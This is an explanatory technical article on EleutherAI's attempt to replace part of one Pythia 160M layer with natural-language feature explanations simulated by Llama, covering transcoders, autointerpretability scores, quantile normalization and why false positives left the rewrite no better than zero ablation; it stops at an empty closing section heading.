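# EleutherAI's Experiment in Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language

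## The idea of replacing part of a model with written explanations

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (January 2025), Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to replace part of one layer of a small language model with written English. They used a language model to write a one-sentence explanation of each of the layer's internal features. A language model then estimated from these explanations how strongly each feature was active at a given point in a text. Paulo and Belrose fed the estimates back into the small model and measured how well it still predicted the next word. The small model did about as badly as when they set the output of the replaced part to zero. They attributed this mainly to explanations that were not specific enough.

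The experiment is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Paulo and Belrose describe the field's most ambitious goal as rewriting whole networks in a form people can understand, without changing how the networks behave or perform. They attempted this for one component of one layer in Pythia 160M, a research model with 160 million parameters.

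### Feedforward networks, neurons and latents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. At each token position, the model carries a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that add to this vector, attention and a feedforward network, or MLP. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The feedforward network processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) stress in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that both parts only add their output to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore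 replace a feedforward network's output with another vector and let the rest of the model run as usual, which is called patching.

A feedforward network's neurons are the numbers computed between its two matrices. Early interpretability researchers tried to describe neurons one at a time, but most are polysemantic, meaning they respond in several unrelated kinds of context, so no short description fits. A common hypothesis is that the concepts a person would recognize correspond to combinations of neurons, and that researchers need a way to separate these combinations.

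The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most widely used tool for this. It descends from work in neuroscience and signal processing on sparse dictionary learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as finding, for data h, a dictionary D and a code z such that h ≈ Dz and z has few nonzero entries. In an SAE, h is a vector from inside the model. The encoder computes z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h. Each entry of z is a latent (many authors say "feature"), and its value is the latent's activation. An SAE has many more latents than h has numbers, but almost all of the latents are zero at any one token. One way to enforce this is the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought the rule to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

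A transcoder has the same build and a different training target. An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder learns to predict a feedforward network's output from that network's input. In the form Dunefsky and colleagues used, it computes

z = ReLU(E·x + b), output = D·z + c

where x is the input to the feedforward network, ReLU sets negative values to zero, E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and b and c are constants. Each latent thus owns one row of E, which fixes when and how strongly it is active, and one column of D, which fixes what it adds to the output. For one latent in the small model GPT-2, the tokens that most directly raised the activation included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other European surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognizable pattern in 41 of 50 randomly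 chosen transcoder latents and in 38 of 50 from an SAE.

The transcoder has an advantage for rewriting a model because it can replace the feedforward network entirely. Paulo and Belrose trained one with the TopK rule and an extra linear skip connection, and ran a parallel test with an SAE on the residual stream.

### How a language model writes and grades an explanation

An SAE or transcoder can have thousands to millions of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model do it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this approach in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on texts in which the neuron was active. A second GPT-4 instance, the simulator, then used only the explanation and a new text to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score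 was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

This score is known to favor explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a case from the OpenAI work in which a unit is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still scores well, because it includes all the true cases and false positives barely lower the score. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become rarer and more specific.

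EleutherAI built a pipeline in 2024, partly in answer to this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) describes how the team first recorded which latents were active over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the latent was active, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed. The model replied with a short explanation. In an example from a July 2024 EleutherAI post, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and an explainer should find that the latent responds to idioms. The cost was about $200 per million latents.

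When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts with the strongest activations, the explanations were narrow and missed the weaker cases. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to explanations that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

To grade the results, Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts in which the latent is active from texts in which it is not. They used two main tests:

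- In detection, a language model sees the explanation and a handful of excerpts, and picks out those that should activate the latent. If the explanation is about American football positions, especially the tight end, an excerpt on the tight end Rob Gronkowski should pass and one on the months in *The Lord of the Rings* should not. The model does not have to find the exact token.
- In fuzzing, the excerpts come with some tokens marked, and the model must judge whether the marks are in the right place. A mark on the word "about" in a sentence on football coaches is wrong even though the topic fits.

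Fuzzing and detection are both at least five times cheaper than simulation. Their scores broadly agreed with those of human raters, with rank correlations over 81 explanations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for simulation. SAE latents also scored well above neurons.

In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 excerpts that activate it and 100 that do not, though by their own estimate a latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. A model that wrongly accepted 5% of the inactive excerpts would lose only 2.5 points of accuracy on this balanced set, but in ordinary text it would produce about 500 false positives for every excerpt that does activate the latent. EleutherAI had already warned in its post that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision. When its researchers asked a model to write new sentences to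 fit an explanation, a significant fraction of the explanations did not yield sentences that activated the latent.

### From describing a latent to standing in for it

The 2025 experiment uses explanations for something harder, which is replacing part of a model. If an explanation captures when a latent is active and how strongly, a reader given the explanation and the text should be able to predict the latent's activation. A transcoder's encoder computes these activations, one for each latent, so Paulo and Belrose replaced the encoder with a language model prompted to predict them. They kept the decoder and patched the result into Pythia. If the explanations are good, Pythia should work almost as well as before. They suggest that, in the limit, one could rewrite every feedforward network in a model this way.

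Such a test is more demanding than a detection score because it covers all the latents at once, including the thousands that should be inactive, and weights each error by how much it harms the model's predictions. However, a bad result can come from either a bad explanation or a simulator that uses a good one poorly, and the final loss does not distinguish between the two.

Paulo and Belrose name two older proposals as forerunners. One is microscope AI, which Hubinger (2019) described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The proposal is to train a model to predict data, examine what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge, so that the model itself never acts in the world. Hubinger reports that Olah used Google Translate as an example. A microscope would give people all the linguistic knowledge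 implicit in the system, not just its translations. Olah imagined eventually being able to do a kind of reverse compilation, turning a network into code that people can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with AI systems that act for themselves, and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability.

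The other forerunner is imitative generalization, which Beth Barnes described in 2021, building on an idea of Paul Christiano's. This method searches for a human-readable object, z, which could be a long set of instructions or a neural network with notes on what each part does. The best z has the highest sum of two terms: how plausible people find z to begin with, and how probable they find the known data if they assume z is true. Barnes's example is a classifier of dog breeds whose training photos show every husky on snow. "White pixels at the bottom" fits those photos as well as "large, fluffy and wolf-like", but people find the second rule far more plausible, and it still works for a husky on grass. Barnes noted that if someone mislabeled a network's snow detector "husky", the label would still fit all the training photos. Barnes hoped people would notice when a note did not fit the network's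 structure, but also doubted that ordinary language could convey everything a network learns at any reasonable length.

Neither proposal came with an experiment of this kind. The closest early one is in the paper of the same title behind OpenAI's 2023 announcement, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). Besides the correlation score, the paper includes an "ablation score", which is measured by patching simulated activations into the network. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give the formula in *Automated Interpretability*. Let A be the average change in GPT-2's output probabilities when simulated activations replace one neuron's true activations, and B the change when the neuron's average activation replaces them. The score is 1 − A/B, so it is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the constant average. The procedure took a lot of compute,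 so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They patched only one neuron at a time, so the rest of the layer always kept its true activations.

The need for such tests became clearer within months. Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the GPT-4 explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether these carried the concepts in the explanations, and found little or no causal effect.

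### Putting a number on the damage

Researchers use cross-entropy loss to measure how much a patch has hurt a language model. At each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. The damage from a substitution is the loss with the substitute in place minus the loss of the intact model.

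A rise in loss of, say, 0.1 nats is hard to interpret without a reference point. One option is zero ablation, the loss when zeros replace the component's output. Gao and colleagues distrust it for the residual stream, because zeroing the whole stream does so much damage that even a poor substitute looks good by comparison. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. They prefer to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss from scratch. By that standard, the same substitution made GPT-4 only as good as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Zeroing a single feedforward network does much less damage, because it removes only one addition to the stream, so a substitute has to be fairly accurate to beat zero ablation there.

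Gao and colleagues also ran the nearest precedent to the EleutherAI experiment. They tried to measure how much performance a model would lose if it could use only the parts that people can interpret, by simulating all the latents of an SAE from explanations. Simulation with GPT-4 would have cost too much, so their explanations were token patterns from an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. The method takes a text that activates a latent, cuts it down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at least half as strongly, and then checks which of the remaining tokens can be replaced with a blank. The result is a short phrase with wildcards. Each match in a new text gives a predicted activation, which Gao and colleagues rescaled to fit the true values as closely as possible. They then decoded the predictions and patched the result into GPT-2 small at layer 8.

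The patched model did better than one in which Gao and colleagues explained only bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. The loss fell further with autoencoders that had more latents in total and fewer active at a time. But bigrams are a weak baseline, and the patterns varied widely in quality. One published pattern was right 97% of the time when it predicted that its latent was active, and it caught 56% of the cases where the latent was active. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. Token patterns also cannot express anything about meaning or topic. Gao and colleagues hoped for more expressive explanations that would still take little compute to simulate. Paulo and Belrose used English sentences and accepted the extra computation, which meant a separate prompt to the simulator for every latent at every token they tested.

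## How the rewriting was done, step by step

Paulo and Belrose worked on the sixth of the twelve layers in Pythia 160M, one of 16 research models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced in *Pythia* (2023). Biderman's team trained the models on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and saved 154 checkpoints, or snapshots, of each model during training. Researchers can therefore compare a damaged Pythia model with earlier stages of the same model.

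As an example, suppose a text ends with the word "search" and Pythia is about to predict what comes next. At that position, the residual stream holds 768 numbers. Pythia runs each layer's attention and feedforward network in parallel, so the input to the sixth feedforward network, x, depends on the first five layers but not on the attention in the sixth. Paulo and Belrose wanted to produce a substitute for this network's output, which is also a vector of 768 numbers.

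### The transcoder and its skip connection

They began by training a transcoder to imitate the feedforward network. It has the form

f(x) = W₂·TopK(W₁·x + b₁) + Wskip·x + b₂

- W₁ is the encoder matrix. Together with the constants b₁, it gives one number for each of the 32,768 latents.
- TopK keeps the 32 largest of these numbers.
- W₂ is the decoder matrix, with a column of 768 numbers for each latent.
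- Wskip·x is the skip connection, a linear function of the input that bypasses the latents.
- b₂ is a constant vector that the transcoder adds at every token.

W₁ and W₂ each contain about 25 million numbers, so the replacement for one feedforward network is about 60% as large as all of Pythia 160M excluding its token embeddings.

Paulo and Belrose trained the transcoder on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. They trained it only to minimize the mean squared difference between its output and the real network's. They started W₂ and Wskip at zero and b₂ at the network's average output, so at first the transcoder gave the same output for every token.

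While the same 32 latents stay active, a small change in x can move their combined output in at most 32 directions, whereas the real network's output can move in up to 768. A companion paper, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), proposed the skip connection to get around this limit. Wskip handles the part of the network's behavior that is a linear function of x, leaving the rest to the latents. Google researchers later trained skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models for much the same reason (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

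The companion paper has scores for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token in each case:

| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Detection score | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Simulation score (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Increase in Pythia's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

Most of the gain in interpretability comes from the switch to a transcoder. The skip connection mainly helps with the loss. Without it, the transcoder raised Pythia's loss slightly more than the SAE did. The drawback of the skip connection is that Wskip, a grid of about 590,000 numbers, stayed in place without any explanation, because Paulo and Belrose replaced only the encoder with English.

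Transcoders also outperformed SAEs on a test model for which researchers know the right answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes this model, whose feedforward network only adds up a few vectors from a fixed, known set. Transcoders did better on every metric and in every configuration, although an SAE has the easier task of reproducing its input.

Transcoders' advantage over plain neurons is less clear than it seemed in early 2025. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that some latents were near-copies of single neurons, with almost the same encoder and decoder directions. These latents accounted for around half or more of all activations in late layers, but very few in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained one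 linear correction to their output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with a transcoder, even though this method reproduced the feedforward network's output less well.

Neurons would still have been a poor choice for the rewriting experiment, which needed descriptions that hold at every activation strength. In the same study, the strongest activations of neurons were about as coherent as those of transcoder latents, but neurons were noticeably less coherent when activations of all strengths were included. Transcoders also had a latent that was truly active on a given two-word phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost no cases for neurons.

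### The explanation and the simulator

Paulo and Belrose used the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues to get a one-sentence explanation and a detection score for each latent. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from a similar transcoder on another small model. The explanation describes the verb "search" and its variants when used about looking for something or someone. It got a perfect score, but the latent is inactive on one "Search" in a list of book titles among the published excerpts. A simulator following the explanation would probably get that token wrong.

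The simulator in the Pythia experiment was Llama 3 Instruct 8B, an open model from Meta with about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M. Llama received one explanation and one text, and rated only how strongly the latent should be active on the text's last token.

Paulo and Belrose prompted Llama to act as a meticulous linguistics researcher and marked the last token with double angle brackets. Llama had to rate how strongly that token related to the explanation, from 0 for no relation to 9 for a strong one. They told it that most tokens should have no relation, that a 1 should be more common than a 2 and a 2 more common than a 3, and that it should give a 9 only when the explanation matched the token exactly. The paper's main text describes the scale as zero to ten, but it also refers to ten possible numbers, which fits the 0 to 9 in the prompt.

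The prompt also introduces a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of an explanation, with the advice to be more certain when the score is high. EleutherAI probably added the score because of preliminary tests on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from Google. In those tests, a simulator identified 42% of the active latents from the explanations alone and 57% or 58% when it also saw a detection or fuzzing score. Switching to a simulator with 70 billion parameters raised the 42% figure only to 44%.

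Paulo and Belrose did not use Llama's single most likely rating. They recorded the probability p(r) that Llama gave to each rating r and took the expected value:

s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

If Llama assigns a 90% probability to 0, 6% to 1 and 4% to 5, then s is 0.26. A latent therefore gets a small positive value even when Llama assigns nearly all the probability to 0, and this happens for thousands of latents at once. In the Gemma tests, the expected values and the most likely ratings had very similar distributions, so the choice between them may not have affected the overall pattern much. But the expected value distinguishes more finely between contexts, which helps rank them in the next step.

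The simulator would have an easier task if it predicted only whether a latent was active, but the model's performance also depends on how strongly the latent is active. Quirke and colleagues trained transcoders whose activations could only be 0 or 1, and found that patching them into the model raised the loss more than patching in ordinary transcoders.

### Quantile normalization

Llama's ratings are not in the same units as the transcoder's activations. Paulo and Belrose also found that high activations were several orders of magnitude more common among Llama's uncorrected predictions than among the true values. Patching these predictions into Pythia gave very poor results.

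They corrected the predictions with quantile normalization, separately for each latent. The formula is

a = F_true⁻¹(F_pred(s))

F_pred(s) is the share of Llama's predictions for this latent that are no higher than s. F_true⁻¹ maps this share to the value at the same rank among the latent's true activations. For example, a prediction higher than 99.95% of the others becomes an activation higher than 99.95% of the true ones, including zeros.

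Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, the average rate in this transcoder (32 out of 32,768), and Llama rates it on 10,000 contexts. In 8,000 of them, the rating is close enough to zero to count as zero, leaving 2,000 non-zero predictions. But 99.9% of the latent's true activations are zero, so it should be active in only about 10 contexts. Normalization therefore keeps about 10 of the highest predictions and sets the others to zero. The predictions it keeps get realistic values, with the highest rating mapped to one of the latent's strongest activations and the tenth-highest to one of its weakest.

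Normalization cannot correct errors in Llama's ranking. If Llama ranked a truly active context 300th, normalization sets its activation to zero, while a false positive in the top ten stays active.

The same example shows why 1,000 contexts are too few. Only one prediction would be kept, so a single rating would set the line between active and inactive. There is also a 37% chance that the latent was not truly active in any of the 1,000 contexts, and normalization would still turn the highest rating into an activation. With 10,000 contexts that chance is below 0.01%, although a latent active on one token in 100,000 would still have the same problem. When Paulo and Belrose tried 1,000 contexts, the predicted distribution was further from the true one and Pythia's loss was much worse.

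The true activations were much easier to get, because Paulo and Belrose could compute them directly with the transcoder's encoder. They did this on 10 million tokens, which would give about 10,000 non-zero values for the latent in the example. They noted that quantiles estimated from a sample are biased and planned to try corrections, but thought the small number of predictions might be the larger problem.

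In a variant, they took the true distribution from the test prompts instead of the 10 million tokens. If the latent was active in exactly seven of the prompts, about seven predictions would be kept. This removes the mismatch between the two samples, but it uses information that a simulator working only from explanations would not have.

### Back into Pythia

After normalization, each of the 32,768 latents has a predicted activation for the word "search". Every latent is now active about as often as it should be, so the average number of active latents per token is close to 32. A particular token can still have many more, so Paulo and Belrose applied TopK again. They decoded the remaining activations and patched the result into Pythia, which then computed the probabilities for the token after "search".

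Llama predicted activations only for the last token of each text, so each text gave one altered prediction. Later layers could still use vectors from earlier positions that contained none of Llama's errors. If Llama had predicted activations for every token, its errors at earlier tokens would also have affected the last one, so in this respect the experiment was easier than fully rewriting even one layer. Paulo and Belrose did not try rewriting several layers at once, because a transcoder makes Pythia perform somewhat worse even with its true activations, and they expected the combined damage to make the model unusable.

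### Partial rewrites and the SAE test

Paulo and Belrose also rewrote only part of the encoder. In a 20% rewrite, for example, Llama supplies the activations of about 6,550 latents and the transcoder's own encoder supplies the rest. They chose the latents either by highest detection score or at random. For comparison, they measured the loss after zeroing out part of the transcoder. They could then see how much the loss rises as Llama simulates more of the latents, and whether explanations can safely replace the latents with high detection scores.

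Such a comparison would be misleading if the latents with the best scores were unimportant to the model. Quirke and colleagues later looked at this in SmolLM2-135M, a model of similar size. They grouped latents by fuzzing score, kept the total number of activations in each group roughly equal, and removed one group at a time. All but two groups had the same effect on the loss, and those two had very high scores. Quirke and colleagues took this as a sign that the most interpretable latents have more influence on the model, so a high score seems unlikely to mean that a latent is unimportant.

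In a parallel test, Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer, under the same conditions but without a skip connection. An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, so a skip connection could copy that input to the output without using the latents. The rest of the procedure was the same, but the SAE test interferes more with Pythia's computation because the patched vector replaces the whole residual stream at that position rather than one addition to it. They evaluated the SAE on 1,000 prompts, a tenth as many as for the transcoder, so its results are less certain.

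### The cost

Simulating the transcoder's 32,768 latents on 10,000 texts requires about 327 million predictions, each with its own prompt. The encoder that Llama replaced needs about 25 million multiplications to compute all the latents at one token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it reads, so even with one-token prompts, the simulation would take about ten million times as much computation as the encoder.

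In the Gemma tests, EleutherAI saved computation by having the simulator predict only the active latents and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones at each token, out of 131,000 in total. That is enough to estimate how often a simulator makes each kind of error. But to run the model on the predictions alone, Paulo and Belrose needed a prediction for every latent, since any of them could be a false positive. They expected 100,000 prompts to bring the normalized distribution in line with the true one, but this would have taken about 3.3 billion predictions, more than they could run.

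## How much performance was lost, and where the errors came from

Before any changes, Pythia had a loss of 3.19 nats on the test prompts. This means it gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 4%. Paulo and Belrose reported most of the damage by comparing the altered model with earlier checkpoints of Pythia:

| Version of Pythia 160M | Share of training data seen by a checkpoint with similar loss |
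|---|---|
| Intact | 100% |
| Transcoder, true activations | about 25% |
| SAE, true activations | about 10% |
| Transcoder, all latents simulated and normalized | 10–15% |
| Transcoder, all latents simulated, no normalization | almost none |

Using the SAE with its true activations hurt performance about as much as using the fully rewritten transcoder, so a large part of the loss came before Llama made any predictions.

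The percentages are rough, because Pythia 160M's loss on these prompts did not fall steadily during training. They can also make small increases in loss look large. The 0.73% increase in loss from the skip transcoder in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* would be about 0.02 nats here. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a larger increase of 0.16 nats, from 3.95 to 4.11, from patching a standard SAE into Pythia 160M, though on a different set of texts.

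Paulo and Belrose's charts also use an unusual measure of damage, the median absolute change in loss, because a few predictions became far worse than the rest and would have dominated the average. If the loss on five tokens changes by +0.1, −0.1, +0.2, −0.3 and +5, the average change is 0.98, but the median absolute change is 0.2. This measure hides how bad the worst predictions are, and it counts an improved prediction as damage.

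Paulo and Belrose did not find a share of the latents that English could safely replace. When they replaced the latents that had the highest detection scores, the loss was only slightly lower than when they set those latents to zero, for every fraction they tried and with both the transcoder and the SAE. Replacing randomly chosen latents was worse than setting them to zero. Without normalization, they could not replace even 20% of the latents while preserving Pythia's performance.

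### The comparison with zero ablation

Paulo and Belrose describe their main result in slightly different ways. In the abstract, they call the loss "statistically similar" to the loss from replacing the transcoder's output with zeros. In the results section, they write that their simulator does slightly better than a predictor that calls every latent inactive. In the conclusion, they write that they could not outperform zero ablation. These statements are compatible if the simulator's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

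It is unclear what Paulo and Belrose set to zero. They describe both setting the transcoder's whole output to zero and calling every latent inactive, without distinguishing between the two. Setting the whole output to zero also removes the skip connection's linear term and the constant, but calling every latent inactive leaves both in place. The linear term and the constant together form a linear approximation of the feedforward network, which should do better than an output of zero.

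If the baseline kept the linear term, the simulated latents added almost nothing useful. If the baseline removed it, the result is worse for the explanations, because the rewritten model kept the linear term and still did no better than a model with no output from this feedforward network. The simulated latents would then have cancelled out most of the linear term's benefit.

Conmy, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope 2, wrote on LessWrong that zero ablation is not a great baseline and that researchers mostly use it for continuity with earlier work. Mean ablation instead replaces a component's output with its average, but researchers have to specify which texts they averaged over. A transcoder with every latent inactive is closer to mean ablation than to zero ablation, because its constant term was initialized to the feedforward network's average output.

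It may seem strange that predictions based on explanations could be worse than no predictions. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 32 latents are truly active, that each adds a vector of length 1, and that all the latents' vectors are perpendicular. If the simulator calls all of them inactive, the squared error is 32. If it picks 32 latents and gets m right, it misses 32 − m true vectors and adds 32 − m wrong ones, so the error is

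(32 − m) + (32 − m) = 64 − 2m

The simulator has to find more than 16 of the 32 active latents to get a lower squared error than it would by predicting that none are active. Pythia's loss does not depend only on squared error, so this threshold is a rough guide, but it fits the poor result for randomly chosen latents.

Smaller predictions would reduce the error. With 8 of the 32 latents right, the error is 48 at full strength but 30 if the simulator multiplies every activation by a quarter. Quantile normalization prevents this because it gives uncertain predictions the same range of strengths as true activations. The rescaling that Gao and colleagues used for their token patterns is a best fit, so it shrinks unreliable predictions.

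### The version that beat zero ablation

The rewritten model did outperform zero ablation in the variant that took the true distribution of activations from the test prompts, but that distribution reveals part of the answer. For example, suppose a latent responds to idioms, and none of the 10,000 test prompts ends in one. Its true activations on these prompts are all zero, so normalization sets all its predictions to zero, even if Llama rated some of the prompts highly. These predictions would be correct even if the explanation were useless.

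The change may also have reduced a distortion in the normalization. The formula maps a latent's highest rating to its highest true activation. In the 10 million tokens, an average latent is active about 10,000 times, so its highest activation is likely to be extreme. In the test prompts, it is active only about 10 times, and the highest of these activations is usually more moderate.

With the larger sample of 10,000 test prompts, each of the 32,768 latents would receive its extreme value on at least one prompt, or about three such values per prompt. With only 1,000 prompts, there would be about 33 per prompt, as many as the total number of latents that should be active. This could partly explain why the loss was so much worse with 1,000 prompts.

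Paulo and Belrose expected that with 100,000 prompts the two versions would converge and the rewritten model would beat zero ablation. Convergence is likely, but the two could converge on performance either better or worse than zero ablation. As the number of test prompts grows, their distribution reveals less about any single prompt, so the version that did well could get worse while the other improves.

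### False positives

Paulo and Belrose attribute the poor results mainly to low specificity. At each token, about 32 latents are active and 32,736 are inactive, so even a small error rate on the inactive ones produces many false positives:

| Specificity | Inactive latents called active | Share of active calls that are correct, if all 32 active latents are found |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
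| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

With the observed specificity of around 80%, Llama would wrongly predict that about 1,300 latents are active at each token, even in a 20% rewrite. The TopK rule keeps only the 32 latents with the highest values, whether or not they should be active. Without normalization, many of the false positives had high values.

Detection scores barely reflect the problem of false positives because they come from balanced tests. A simulator with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would score 80% on such a test, about the average detection score for a skip transcoder of this size. Raising its specificity to 99.9% would remove more than 99% of its false positives but raise its score only to about 90%.

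With only 100 inactive excerpts per latent, the test is also too small to identify explanations that are specific enough. An explanation that gives false positives in 3% of inactive contexts has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 inactive excerpts right. If every latent had an explanation like this, there would be almost 1,000 false positives per token. Checking for a specificity of 99.9% would take thousands of inactive excerpts per latent.

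Detection scores are still informative. When Paulo and Belrose grouped the explanations by detection score, those with higher scores had higher sensitivity and specificity, and the same was true for fuzzing scores. This fits with the partial rewrites, in which replacing the best-scoring latents did less damage than replacing random ones.

Normalization removes most of the false positives, but it also removes many correct predictions. Suppose again that a latent is active in 10 of 10,000 contexts, and that Llama's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Llama correctly calls the latent active in 8 contexts and wrongly calls it active in 1,998. Normalization keeps only the 10 highest of these 2,006 predictions. If Llama's ratings were no higher for the correct predictions than for the false ones, the chance that any of those 10 was correct would be about 4%.

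After normalization, specificity is no longer a useful measure of success. If 32 latents are active and all of them are wrong, specificity is still 99.9%, because 32,704 latents are correctly at zero. The number of correct latents among the 32 is what matters, since every false positive takes the place of a latent that should have been active.

### Tests on Gemma 2 9B

EleutherAI's tests on Gemma 2 9B separate these errors more clearly. The tests used an SAE on layer 11 with 131,000 latents, of which about 50 are active at a time. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder with a simulator had almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance, so Paulo and Belrose tested separately whether a simulator could identify the active latents, identify the inactive ones, and predict activation strengths.

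For each of more than 1,000 texts, they showed Llama 3.1 8B the explanations of all the active latents and of 1,000 random inactive ones. Llama had to decide whether each latent was active on the last token. Besides the larger simulator and the prompts with scores, they also tried a finetuned Llama:

| Simulator and explanations | Sensitivity | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, explanations from excerpts of all strengths | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
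| Llama 8B, explanations from the strongest excerpts | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Finetuned Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B with fuzzing scores | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B with detection scores | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 70B | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

Adding a score to the prompt helped most, and it did not lower specificity compared with the plain 8B model. Finetuning made Llama better at recognizing inactive latents but worse at recognizing active ones. The finetuned model used explanations from the strongest excerpts, so it is fairer to compare its 0.28 with 0.34 than with 0.42.

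F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of latents predicted to be active that actually are. The F1 values in the table are low, but they still overstate performance because Llama saw only 1,000 of the inactive latents. With a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of about 90%, it would correctly identify 21 of 50 active latents and make 100 false positives, for an F1 of about 0.25. If it had to judge all 131,000 latents, it would still find 21 active ones but make about 13,000 false positives, and F1 would fall to about 0.003.

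AUC is the probability that Llama rates a random active latent higher than a random inactive one. At an AUC of 0.82, an active latent still ranks below 18% of the inactive ones on average, or more than 23,000 of the 131,000 latents.

Stricter cutoffs did not solve the problem, because they removed correct predictions at almost the same rate as false ones. When EleutherAI counted a latent as active if Llama gave it at least a 50% probability of being active, about 9,000 latents per token qualified, including 40% of the truly active ones. With a cutoff of 99.9%, about 170 qualified, which was still more than three times the correct number, and they included only about 1% of the truly active ones.

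Quantile normalization might do better than a single cutoff because it treats each latent separately. If a latent's explanation is so broad that Llama gives it high ratings on most texts, normalization still keeps only a few of that latent's predictions. With one cutoff for all latents, broad explanations can account for most of the predictions kept.

If Llama confused latents with similar effects, the damage to Gemma might be small. To check for this, Paulo and Belrose matched each predicted latent with a truly active one, choosing the pairs so that the latents' decoder vectors were as similar as possible overall. Even with this generous matching, they found no sign that Llama picked similar latents when it failed to pick the right ones.

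### Predicting the strength of an activation

EleutherAI tested how well Llama could predict activation strength only on latents that were truly active. Llama rated each one from 0 to 9, and these ratings had a correlation of between 0.16 and 0.21 with the true activations. At 0.21, the ratings account for about 4% of the variation in strength. Explanations from the strongest excerpts gave the highest correlation, although they were worse for identifying active latents. Adding fuzzing or detection scores made little difference.

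Paulo and colleagues argued in 2024 that better predictions of whether a latent is active would help more than better estimates of how strongly it activates. They reasoned that because a latent is almost always inactive, a predictor that only identifies when it is active, and then always gives its average strength, should capture most of the variation in its activation. But strength also determines which latents matter most at a given token.

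Paulo and Belrose gave Gemma only some of the SAE's active latents, with their true activations and no false positives. They compared Gemma's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With the strongest 20% of the active latents, or about 10 per token, the divergence was of the same order of magnitude as with all of them. When they chose latents at random, they needed most of the active ones to get a similar result.

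Llama recognized strongly active latents better than weakly active ones, so Gemma sometimes produced coherent text even when Llama found fewer than half of the active latents. On some texts, however, Llama found more than half but missed some of the strongest, and the divergence rose above 10 nats, even though Gemma received the correct activation for every latent Llama found.

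## What the result says about feature explanations, and what followed

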